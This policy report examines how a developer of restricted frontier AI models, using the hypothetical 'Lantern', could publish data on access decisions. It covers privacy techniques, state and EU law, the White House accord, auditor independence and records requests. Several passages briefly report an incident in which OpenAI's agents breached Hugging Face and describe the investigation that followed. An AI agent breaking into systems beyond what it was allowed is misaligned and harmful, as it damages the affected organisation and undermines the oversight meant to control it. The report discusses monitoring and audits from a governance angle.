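The tests for drift need detailed data about individual applicants, and publishing that data can do harm. If Lantern published record 217 in full, anyone could learn that a 30-person foreign security firm works inside hospital networks and that nine of its staff accounts lack phishing-resistant logins. Publication can also hurt the developer's business and organisations that already have access, and it can hurt the public if it teaches impostors how to pass vetting. The evidence for these harms is uneven, and much of it comes from related problems.

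### Holders as targets for theft

Access to strong AI models is valuable to thieves. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) described cases investigated by Google and its security firm Mandiant, in which criminals ran AI models on accounts they had broken into. Some victims were billed up to $1 million before they shut the thieves out, and one reseller advertised unlimited use of the most advanced models for about $60 a month. Access to a model that writes exploits would presumably be worth more to thieves. But the thieves in these cases seem to have taken whatever credentials they could find, so hiding the victims' names probably wouldn't have protected them.

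Keeping the partners secret would probably not have prevented the reported misuse of Mythos Preview either. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a small private group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it, apparently not for attacks. One member reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, and Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a vendor's systems. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If he is right, the risk depends mainly on how many people have credentials, and much less on whether outsiders know who employs them.

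*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out seven kinds of security risk from giving outside evaluators access. It is based on workshops that RUSI held with AI companies, evaluators and security specialists, and Google supported the project. The risks include theft of an evaluator's credentials and exploitation of access that stays open after the authorised period. The paper acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical and that few incidents are public. A register could reduce the risk from lingering access, because an auditor could compare its end dates with the accounts that still work.

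A register might also help an attacker choose a victim. If it listed most of a country's electricity companies, those missing from it might look less well defended. Lantern can reduce this risk by leaving out each holder's stated use and by giving only a region for holders in sectors with few members.

### What Glasswing's partners did

Anthropic's agreements with its Glasswing partners contained confidentiality terms, and according to Quartz (2026), the earlier policy required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic said partners had asked for this protection, partly because they feared that attackers would target them (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). In May, about five weeks after the launch, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement. They could also share findings,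 tools and code with other companies, regulators, the press or the public, subject to the usual rules on responsible disclosure.

Only Anthropic has given this account of who wanted the terms, and the company also benefited from controlling early information about its model. The fear is still plausible. Microsoft and Google, which Anthropic named on the first day, face constant attacks whether or not they appear on a list, so their willingness to be named is weak evidence that a regional water company could safely be named too.

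Anthropic didn't name the 150 organisations it selected in June, but journalists reported some of the names almost at once. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported a day earlier, citing unnamed people, that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that named NATO. The names in ComplexDiscovery, which trace back to the same newspaper, also include Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, along with at least 14 countries. Withholding the list mostly hid the organisations that were too obscure to interest journalists.

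Some holders of access want the publicity. On 21 November Data Ingenious, an Indian email and software company, announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its chief executive wrote on X that the model's security was "now delivered to our customers". Anthropic's page had left unclear whether any organisation outside the United States had the newest Mythos model. If the announcement is accurate, at least one did. The company also lists itself as a member of Anthropic's partner network, a commercial tie that a register would record. It didn't disclose its tier or who on its staff could use the model.

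Under the relaxed terms, each partner decides whether to disclose its access. Partners that sell security products will probably be more likely than others to announce it, so a list compiled from announcements would overstate the share of security vendors. Lantern could avoid this bias by naming access holders by default and letting any of them ask to be listed only by category, with a reason that an auditor can read. It should also publish how many holders asked for this.

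### Refused applicants, customers and impostors

Publishing a refusal could do lasting damage to a security firm, because its clients need to trust it. The firm in record 217 might fix its nine accounts within a week and still lose hospital contracts a year later because a public list showed "inadequate security controls" next to its name. Some firms would avoid that risk by not applying, so the log would understate demand. There is little direct evidence of how large this effect would be. The Federal Reserve's list of applicants doesn't help, because it gives no reasons for refusals.

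Being publicly left out can also help an organisation. Glasswing had no Indian members at first, and Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide and should be included. Indian organisations were among those added in June, although the letter may not have been the reason. Lantern can let applicants decide whether to disclose a refusal by keeping refused firms' names confidential and allowing any firm to publish its own refusal letter.

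Developers have customers and trade secrets to protect. Hurel and colleagues write that AI companies fear outside access will leak a model's architecture, training data or weights. A register of who has access or a count of refusals contains none of these, so this fear is a reason to limit access but not to hide who has it.

Figures on use are more sensitive. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* page lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. If a register stated that a holder had received two billion tokens of output, readers could estimate that part of its bill at $250,000 before any credits. Competing developers would learn which customers to pursue. The concentration index gives outsiders most of what they need without these figures.

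Publishing the criteria could harm the public by helping impostors prepare convincing applications. OpenAI has reported that impostors seeking remote jobs looked into tools that might get them past identity checks. This is only indirect evidence about access programmes, because the impostors were targeting employers, but it makes the danger credible.

The harm from publishing a criterion depends on what kind it is. Publishing a requirement for phishing-resistant logins does little harm, because an applicant can meet it only by installing them, which makes it safer to grant that applicant access. Publishing the signs reviewers use to recognise a forged company registration would mainly help forgers. Lantern can therefore publish what applicants must do and keep its methods of detecting lies confidential.

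### How a small cell identifies a firm

Removing names isn't always enough to protect firms, because a reader might still identify them from a *small cell*, a figure that covers very few parties. The smallest group in the comparison of Lantern's competitors with other applicants is the six low-risk competitors.

| Risk class | Competitors granted | Others granted | All granted |
|---|---|---|---|
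| High | 9 of 24 | 25 of 66 | 34 of 90 |
| Low | 6 of 6 | 200 of 204 | 206 of 210 |
| Both | 15 of 30 | 225 of 270 | 240 of 300 |

Suppose Lantern also broke the six down by country, and one was Dutch. Anyone who knew that only one Dutch firm competed with the developer would learn that the firm had applied, that reviewers considered it low-risk and that it had access.

The cell reveals how Lantern rated the refused competitors, even without the countries. Lantern granted all six low-risk applications, so the 15 competitors it refused must all have been in the high-risk class. If a salesperson tells a hospital that Lantern refused one of these competitors, the hospital can conclude that Lantern rated the firm high-risk. The salesperson may not have known that, and the refused firm has had no chance to dispute it in public.

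Outsiders can also combine figures from different publishers. If Lantern reported ten Tier 2 holders and a US agency reported nine American ones, readers could work out that one holder was foreign.

### Broader categories and suppression

The simplest way to protect the six firms is to merge categories. Lantern could drop the split by risk class and publish only the bottom row, in which no group has fewer than 30 firms. But that row alone would misleadingly make Lantern look biased, because the gap between competitors and other firms disappears only when the figures are split by risk class.

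Suppression replaces a small count with a blank. The American agency that runs Medicare doesn't release counts from 1 to 10, so under its rule the 6 would have to be blank. A reader could easily work it out, either by subtracting the 24 competitors in the high-risk class from the total of 30 or by subtracting 9 from the 15 grants.

To stop this, Lantern would have to blank a second cell in the same row and another in the same column. In a table this small, that means removing all four figures in the middle. The remaining totals would be consistent with any number of low-risk competitors from 0 to 19, and nobody could make the comparison by risk class. Larger tables lose a smaller share of their cells, but statisticians need software to find every combination of totals that would reveal a hidden figure.

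### Delayed release

Delay works well for information that soon stops being dangerous. A software flaw does little harm once everyone has installed the fix, so researchers routinely wait before publishing the details. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found through Glasswing, including some it has not yet reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, used the ledger to check Anthropic's claims. He found that 1,654 of the 7,349 entries were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. The remaining 5,276 were validated flaws, of which 217 were fixed, 193 had yet to be reported to maintainers, and the rest were with maintainers. He could check the claims using each entry's status, before it was safe to publish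 the details of every flaw.

Delaying publication protects a holder's identity less well, because the holder is a target for as long as it has access. Waiting until its access ends would solve that problem, but a developer that never opened the tier could then keep the list secret indefinitely. Lantern could publish the name of a Tier 2 holder when its access ends or after one year, whichever comes first.

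If rivals catch up as quickly as Anthropic forecast, even a one-year delay would mean that the public learned who had received a head start only after it was over. The UK institute's 17-day exclusion would also have become public long after anyone could object. Lantern should therefore publish the number of holders by country immediately, grouping together countries with few holders, and delay only the names.

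### Bands and the national security precedent

A band gives a range instead of an exact count. American companies have used bands for more than a decade to report two kinds of secret government demands for their users' data: national security letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge, and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which a special court oversees largely in secret.

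After Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance in June 2013, technology companies asked to publish how many surveillance demands they received. The government offered to let them publish a combined total of these demands and ordinary police requests, in bands of 1,000. Facebook and Microsoft accepted. Google objected that combining the two would be a step backwards for its users, since it already reported national security letters separately. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn took the matter to the surveillance court, and in January 2014 the government agreed to let companies report national security demands separately, in bands. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 gave companies a choice of four reporting formats.

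| Width of band | Lowest band | What the company may report | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0–999 | Letters, orders for the content of messages, and other orders, each separately | Every six months |
| 500 | 0–499 | Letters and orders, each separately | Every six months |
| 250 | 0–249 | All demands together | Every six months |
| 100 | 0–99 | All demands together, after a one-year delay | Every year |

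A company that reports more categories must use wider bands. In the formats that separate letters from orders, it must wait six months before reporting orders, or 540 days if they concern a product that had never received one before. Without the longer delay, a suspect might infer from a sudden rise above the lowest band that the government had just learned how to monitor that product.

Twitter wanted to publish narrower ranges and to state when it had received no demands of a particular kind. Every band begins at zero, so a company with no demands must report the same range as one with 99 or 249. When the government refused, Twitter sued in October 2014, arguing that the limits violated its right to free speech. The government answered that precise figures would help adversaries work out which services it was monitoring and move to others.

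In 2017 the trial judge in Twitter's lawsuit declined to rule for the government on the evidence she had, but she did so in 2020 after reading a classified declaration. A federal appeals court upheld her decision in 2023, finding the restriction narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest in national security, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. The appeals court also held that Twitter's lawyers had no right to see the classified evidence, so the company lost a nine-year dispute without being able to test the main argument against it.

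These bands would be too wide to be useful for an access programme. Lantern's 240 grants and 60 denials both fall in the range 0–249, as do the roughly 20 companies in the GPT-5.6 preview. Bands of ten would fit Lantern better, though readers could still calculate only a range for each approval rate.

| Group | Exact approval rate | Range that bands of ten allow |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors, all | 50% | 26–63% |
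| Others, all | 83% | 79–85% |
| Competitors, high-risk | 38% | 0–45% |
| Others, high-risk | 38% | 29–48% |

The two overall ranges don't overlap, so readers could still see that competitors did worse. The two high-risk ranges overlap almost completely, so readers couldn't tell whether reviewers had treated similar firms alike. Bands, like merged categories, can therefore show a disparity while hiding the data that might explain it.

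Lantern's reviewers could also refuse from 10 to 19 high-risk competitors in each half-year without changing the published band. A band that starts at zero would hide the first time a government directed Lantern to refuse someone. If Lantern receives no government requests, it should report zero instead of a band, unless the agency concerned can convince an independent reviewer that publishing the number itself would be dangerous.

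### Random noise

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, protects firms by adding random noise to published figures. Its guarantee compares two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes a particular firm. For any published result,

probability with the firm ≤ e^ε × probability without the firm,

and the same holds with the two swapped. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7. A reader who thought there was an even chance that Lantern had refused a certain firm could be at most 73% sure after seeing the published figure. The guarantee holds whatever else the reader knows, which suppression can't promise.

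For a count, Lantern can draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off quickly on either side. Its standard deviation is √2 ÷ ε. At ε = 1, that is about 1.4, and 95% of draws fall within 3 of zero. This is a trivial 0.6% of the 225 grants to firms that weren't competitors, but about a quarter of the count of six low-risk competitors, which could easily be published as 4 or 8.

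The noise widens the margin of error of the test for bias by only about a quarter. Each of the 300 decided applications belongs to one of eight cells, defined by risk class, competitor status and outcome, so Lantern can add noise to all eight at ε = 1 without weakening the protection for any application. Competitors got 15 grants, about the number expected from the approval rates in each risk class. Chance alone gives the difference between the actual and expected numbers a standard deviation of about 2.1 grants, and the noise raises it to about 2.6. The test was already weak with so few applicants, but suppressing the cells would have made it impossible.

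Noise can also produce odd results, such as a negative number of refusals, which staff would have to round up to zero. The counts of applications would no longer add up, so readers couldn't use them to spot mistakes. Lantern could avoid this by publishing its main totals exactly and adding noise only to the smaller cells. Somebody who already knew the outcomes of 299 decided applications could then work out the last one, but hardly anyone outside Lantern would know that many.

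Protection also weakens with each publication, because the privacy parameters add up. If a firm appears in four tables with ε = 1 each, the total is 4, and a reader who was 50% sure of a guess about the firm could become up to 98% sure. Lantern also must not publish the same count again with fresh noise, since averaging 16 such figures would reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 to 0.35. It has to set a total ε for each firm in advance and decide which tables to use it on. The US Census Bureau set a total of 19.61 for the 2020 census data used to redraw voting districts. That gives much weaker protection than a total of 1, but it covered many tables, and Alabama still sued, unsuccessfully, over the distortion of counts for small areas.

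A dishonest developer could draw the noise repeatedly until the figures looked good. To guard against this, Lantern could record the starting number for its random generator in the tamper-evident log before the half-year ends, so an auditor could later rerun the calculation and check the published figures.

### Dividing the data by audience

The most sensitive figures are often needed to tell whether a suspicious pattern has an innocent explanation. Lantern can give them to fewer people instead of blurring them for everybody. Mortgage data already work roughly this way, with a reduced version for the public and confidential records for some researchers. Vetted researchers would sign confidentiality agreements and use the data on a secure system, and Lantern would check their results for small cells before publication. Whichever outside body holds the confidential records should choose the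 researchers, because Lantern could favour sympathetic ones.

The table matches each item with the widest audience that can see it without serious harm. Regulators and auditors can also see everything in the rows above theirs.

| Data item | Audience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for each tier, including past versions | Public | Applicants need them in order to comply, and a change may be a sign of drift |
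| Exact totals received, granted, denied, returned, withdrawn and pending | Public | They don't identify firms, and readers can check that they balance |
| Waiting times, and the share of applications still open after 30, 90 and 180 days | Public | They reveal shelved applications without naming anyone |
| Total appeals and reversals | Public | Six reversals identify nobody unless Lantern breaks them down further |
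| Denials by reason, and outcomes by competitor status and risk class, with noise | Public | Outsiders can run a rough test for bias |
| Government requests by type, including zeros | Public | The change from none to one is important, and an agency can argue for an exception |
| Holders by tier, region, sector and commercial tie, with small groups merged | Public | It shows who benefits without providing a list of targets |
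| Concentration index for each tier | Public | It reveals unequal use without disclosing any holder's bill |
| Names of Tier 1 holders, with dates | Public | Their access is less valuable to thieves, and a holder at special risk can ask to appear as a category |
| Names of Tier 2 holders, when access ends or after one year | Public | Delay gives some protection, and the fixed limit prevents permanent secrecy |
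| Exact small cells | Vetted researchers | Noise widens the margin of error in a test that is already weak |
| Application files without names, with checkable facts and commercial ties | Vetted researchers | They need the facts to compare similar firms, though some files will remain recognisable |
| Names of current Tier 2 holders | Vetted researchers | They can compare the list with the developer's investors and customers before the year is over |
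| Names of refused applicants, with the facts behind each refusal | Regulator or auditor | Publication could harm the firm and expose its weaknesses, and the firm can publish its own letter |
| Each holder's use of the model | Regulator or auditor | It exposes spending, and the auditor needs it to check the concentration index |
| Signs that reviewers use to detect false identities | Regulator or auditor | Publication would mainly help impostors |
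| Text of secret government requests | Regulator or auditor with security clearance | Somebody outside the agency and the developer has to check whether "informed" really meant "directed" |

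## Who can require, check and publish the data

Dividing Lantern's data by audience works only if someone outside the company can demand the records. The six main ways to get data on access decisions out of a company differ in who controls what becomes public.

| Route | Who controls what becomes public | Can it reach a developer's refusals? | Can it reach the government's list of trusted partners? |
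|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report | Whoever writes it | Yes | Yes |
| Contract with an auditor | The auditor and its client, by agreement | Yes | Only if an agency hires the auditor |
| Statute | The legislature | Yes | Only if Congress passes it |
| Freedom-of-information request | The agency, then a judge | Only if an agency holds a copy | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Lawsuit | A judge | Only if they bear on the claim | Only if it bears on the claim |
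| Report to a legislature | The agency and the committee | Only if the agency collects them | Yes |

Because companies and officials both influence who gets access, outsiders will probably need more than one way to get the data. Lantern's auditor might find an entry marked "consent required" but would have no right to see the agency's reasons. A records request might turn up the agency's emails but not the 60 denials.

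### How long voluntary reports last

Voluntary reporting is the quickest way to get data published and the easiest to abandon. Twitter published its first transparency report in 2012 and reported regularly for a decade. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it published no full worldwide report until September 2024, and that report used a new format that was hard to compare with the old one. It did publish a report on its European operations in November 2023, because the EU's Digital Services Act required one.

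AI developers' disclosures have also gone up and down. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after its researchers asked companies to submit disclosures directly, and later fell to 40. The fall partly reflects new questions and newly added companies, so the index is a rough guide to how much any one developer's openness changed.

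The evidence that publicity changes companies' conduct is stronger when outsiders do the measuring. In 2018 the Gender Shades audit published error rates for face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, broken down by sex and skin type. *Actionable Auditing* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, 2019) tested the products again and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Nobody had tested those two before, so they may also have been improving, but the three companies named in the first audit had clearly improved.

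The researchers could do this without the companies' help by sending every product the same photographs. They could not send Lantern 30 invented security firms, because those ought to fail an identity check. Outsiders who want to measure access decisions therefore depend on the developer's own records, and a developer that dislikes the results can stop supplying the records.

### What the laws and bills require

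California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, which means making the model available to a third party. Releasing a model only to vetted partners therefore triggers a report, unless they receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. The report covers the model's languages, types of output and intended uses, and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. Large developers also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Lantern could meet these requirements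 without disclosing how many firms had applied. It could also leave out a condition it had imposed on a single holder, since that condition would not be generally applicable.

The act also requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. If Lantern wrote its admission criteria into the framework as a safeguard, these duties would probably extend to the criteria, and reviewers who ignored them to keep out a competitor would put the company in breach of the law. But developers don't have to put their criteria there, and the extra liability is a reason to leave them on a help page. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties,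 so a refused firm would have to persuade that office to act.

SB 53 also has a sensible rule on redaction. A developer may remove information from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. If the same rule covered access data, Lantern could withhold a holder's name but would have to disclose that it had done so.

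The act gives the state government some information that the public can't see. Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, which are exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 2027 the office must also send the legislature and governor an annual report, with anonymised totals, on critical safety incidents. This would be a good format for statistics on access, but the report covers only those incidents. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July didn't trigger mandatory reporting, because the act defines critical incidents around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. An unfair refusal of access would be much further from that definition.

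New York's RAISE Act has the same gap. The two states' laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. The office might be able to ask how vetting works as a safeguard. It would have more trouble justifying a rule on refusal counts, because Governor Kathy Hochul sought amendments to the original bill, arguing that its broad obligations weren't specific enough.

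The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety mitigation. Signatories have to describe their mitigations for the most capable models in reports to the EU's AI Office, which can ask for more information. The public gets at most a summary. The office could plausibly ask a developer how it chose its vetted users, but its authority depends on the model being on the European market. A developer that gave a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 at first, could argue that the model wasn't on that market. The EU might therefore find it hardest to examine decisions that exclude Europeans completely.

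The Great American AI Act, proposed in Congress, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to De Mooy. De Mooy also mentions a bill on reporting AI incidents.

| Measure | Closest requirement to access data | Requires data on individual access decisions or totals? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | General restrictions on use, in a public report | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |
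| RAISE Act (New York) | The same as SB 53 | No | Final version signed in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Code of practice (EU) | Description of vetted access, if used as a mitigation, in a report to the AI Office | No | In use since 2025; Commission has had enforcement powers under the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (US) | Transparency duties and independent audits | None in De Mooy's summary | Still a proposal in August 2026 |
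| AI Incident Reporting Act (US) | Notice to Congress after a report of a serious incident | None in De Mooy's summary | Still a proposal in August 2026 |

The date for New York comes from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A statute on access data would also need a scope that developers can't interpret for themselves. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. Employers decide whether the law covers their own tools, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a missing report meant a violation or a tool outside the law. A developer could likewise avoid reporting by calling Tier 2 a pilot or a research partnership. A safer definition would cover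 any model or function that some outside parties can use but the general public can't.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "police yourselves".

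Its four clauses are quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company promises to

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity, and that stop the models from hacking into systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking those controls and fixing faults;
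- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on the same question;
- have an independent committee of its board receive reports from all of them.

The word "access" appears once in these clauses, where it refers to a model getting into a computer system. None of the four clauses covers which people or organisations get access to a model. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the clauses contain no promise to publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

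A company could still bring vetting within the accord by treating it as one of its cybersecurity controls. The auditor would then check whether the control works as intended, and would probably look for unvetted firms that had been given access, but would have no reason to look for suitable firms that had been refused it. An audit that counts only firms wrongly let in would encourage Lantern's reviewers to refuse doubtful cases, which could make drift more likely.

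The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and agreed the first dates. CNA (2026) reported them from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
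| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; "aim" for the independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

The deadlines let outsiders check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. But the auditors examine model safety, so meeting every deadline would produce no figures on access. The accord also doesn't cover the government's own list of trusted partners, because only companies made promises in it. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, and legislators who did so could add access decisions to what the auditors examine.

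### What an auditor may publish

If an auditor hired by Lantern discovered that its reviewers had put competitors in the wrong risk class, the auditor's contract would determine whether anybody else found out. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But in October Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. The two people said that the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though one said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

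Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may say whether it made major redactions.

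The three arrangements would treat a finding about access differently. An evaluator with Anthropic's established terms could publish that a developer had refused access to half of its competitors, but a new firm would need Anthropic's approval. Under OpenAI's practice, the finding might be removed as confidential business information, although readers could learn that something important was missing. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Customer lists and the names of refused applicants would almost certainly count as confidential, and totals might too.

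These talks concerned tests of models, which raise a stronger fear of leaks than a table of refusals would. A developer that insisted on approving such a table would therefore need another justification. Lantern and its auditor could avoid the argument by specifying in their contract which tables will be published, before either has seen the results.

Auditors who are free to publish may still not write a frank report. Two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's offices. They had planned two days but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only for the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had agreed seven questions in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators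 stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were influenced by a fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An auditor who hopes Lantern will renew its contract would feel the same pressure, probably more strongly.

Some of the protections under discussion would particularly harm audits of access. One would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Detecting a moderate bias at Lantern takes either several years of data or pooled records from several programmes, and a team confined to one developer couldn't pool records across programmes. Each auditor could instead send figures in an agreed format to a body that adds them up, but someone would first have to create that body.

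An auditor who has to bargain over access would do well to ask for many records. In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two groups, and had an auditing program estimate how differently each classifier treated two sets of people. More examples and more computing power improved the estimates more than seeing the classifier's inner workings did. In a second experiment, the developer sometimes reported its classifier's answer to a different question from the one asked, and seeing the inner workings was decisive.

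The comparison with human reviewers is loose because nobody can have one reviewer assess the same application a hundred times. Still, the first quantity measured is the same kind of gap as the 33-point difference between Lantern's approval rates for competitors and for other firms. A simple table of outcomes is enough to reveal such a gap, but detecting a false entry in the table requires the underlying files.

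### Records requests and lawsuits

Outsiders don't need the government's cooperation to ask for its records. On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit in Washington, sent requests under the Freedom of Information Act to agencies including BIS, the export-control bureau, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The letters, published as Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), asked for

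- the full text of the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release;
- records naming the companies that took part in it, were invited to, or were considered;
- records of the legal authority behind it;
- the same information about Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, including its terms of participation.

The request for companies "considered" is useful because it would produce something like a full list of candidates, which invitation-only programmes rarely publish. But it covers companies considered for the review framework, and the organisations that got Mythos 5 in June as trusted partners may not count as participants in that framework. The letter mentions the undisclosed list of those partners as a reason for the request but doesn't separately ask for it.

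Protect Democracy wants to know whether the government's interventions serve the public or private and partisan interests. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump had taken a close personal interest in companies' donations to his political causes, and says the report covers AI companies and their customers. It offers no evidence that a donation influenced any access decision, but without the records, outsiders could not easily establish or rule out such influence.

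Protect Democracy asked for the records within the statutory deadline of 20 working days, which would have ended on 4 September. By mid-October, the requests had still not led to publication of the main document, the framework.

The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information and commercial information that companies supply in confidence. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the commercial exemption easier to use by no longer requiring proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. That exemption might cover a list of partners that OpenAI had shared with officials. A separate law keeps information from export-licence applications confidential, which would protect many of BIS's files on foreign users. Protect Democracy anticipated some of these limits by asking the agencies to release whatever parts of a document they could and to list what they withheld,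 with the grounds. Such a list can be useful because it shows that a record exists and who wrote it.

Lawsuits can force the government to explain a decision to a judge. Legion LegalTech sued the United States in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after the directive against Anthropic's models. Protect Democracy, citing the complaint, reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to suspend access. In a case like this, the government normally has to produce the record on which it acted. But Commerce lifted the controls a week after the complaint, and the court may decide that there is nothing left to rule on. Lawsuits can take years, so the government can avoid scrutiny this way when its restrictions last only weeks.

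Customers who lost access had no easier case against Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. A firm that was refused access from the start has even weaker grounds to sue, because it never had a contract and American law generally lets companies choose their customers.

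### A minimum for the government

The government could also report regularly on its own reviews to Congress and the public. De Mooy proposes that the review framework require at least three things: annual unclassified statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided; unclassified summary reports to Congress; and prompt public notice, with a stated basis, whenever a review leads to a restriction. She would also limit the government to five outcomes: letting a release proceed, letting it proceed with conditions, limiting deployment, delaying the release for a set period to gather evidence, or restricting it under a named legal power. Each outcome would need a written rationale tied to published standards.

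The fixed outcomes would act like Lantern's reason codes. If the public notice had been required in June, officials would have had to list an outcome for GPT-5.6, such as "limited deployment". That would have narrowed the dispute over whether they had approved OpenAI's partners or had only been told about them.

The statistics count models, however, while access decisions concern organisations. A year's table might show that eight models were reviewed and two were restricted for an average of 16 days, but include nothing about the roughly 100 organisations that received early access or those that didn't. De Mooy objects that researchers, smaller firms and civil-society groups have no standing to negotiate a place on that list. Her minimum would address that concern better if it also included the number of organisations considered, approved and refused for each restricted model.

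Officials worry that a detailed account of the tests could help people defeat them, and they have other reasons to resist disclosure. De Mooy notes that developers can get around a published threshold by keeping a training run just under a limit on computing power, or by adding dangerous abilities afterwards with methods that need little computing. The scheme is also voluntary. Since the executive order can't force companies to hand over models, a company that dislikes publicity could decline to take part, and the government would then learn less about the most dangerous systems.

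These arguments are strong when applied to test methods and fairly strong for exact thresholds, but much weaker for totals, dates and outcomes, which don't help anybody pass a test or write an exploit. The argument about voluntary cooperation is harder to dismiss, but companies already want to be seen taking part, and De Mooy suggests the government could let them advertise that a model had completed the review. The coalition pressing for the framework's publication had more than 25 members by early September, according to Stan, and was led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

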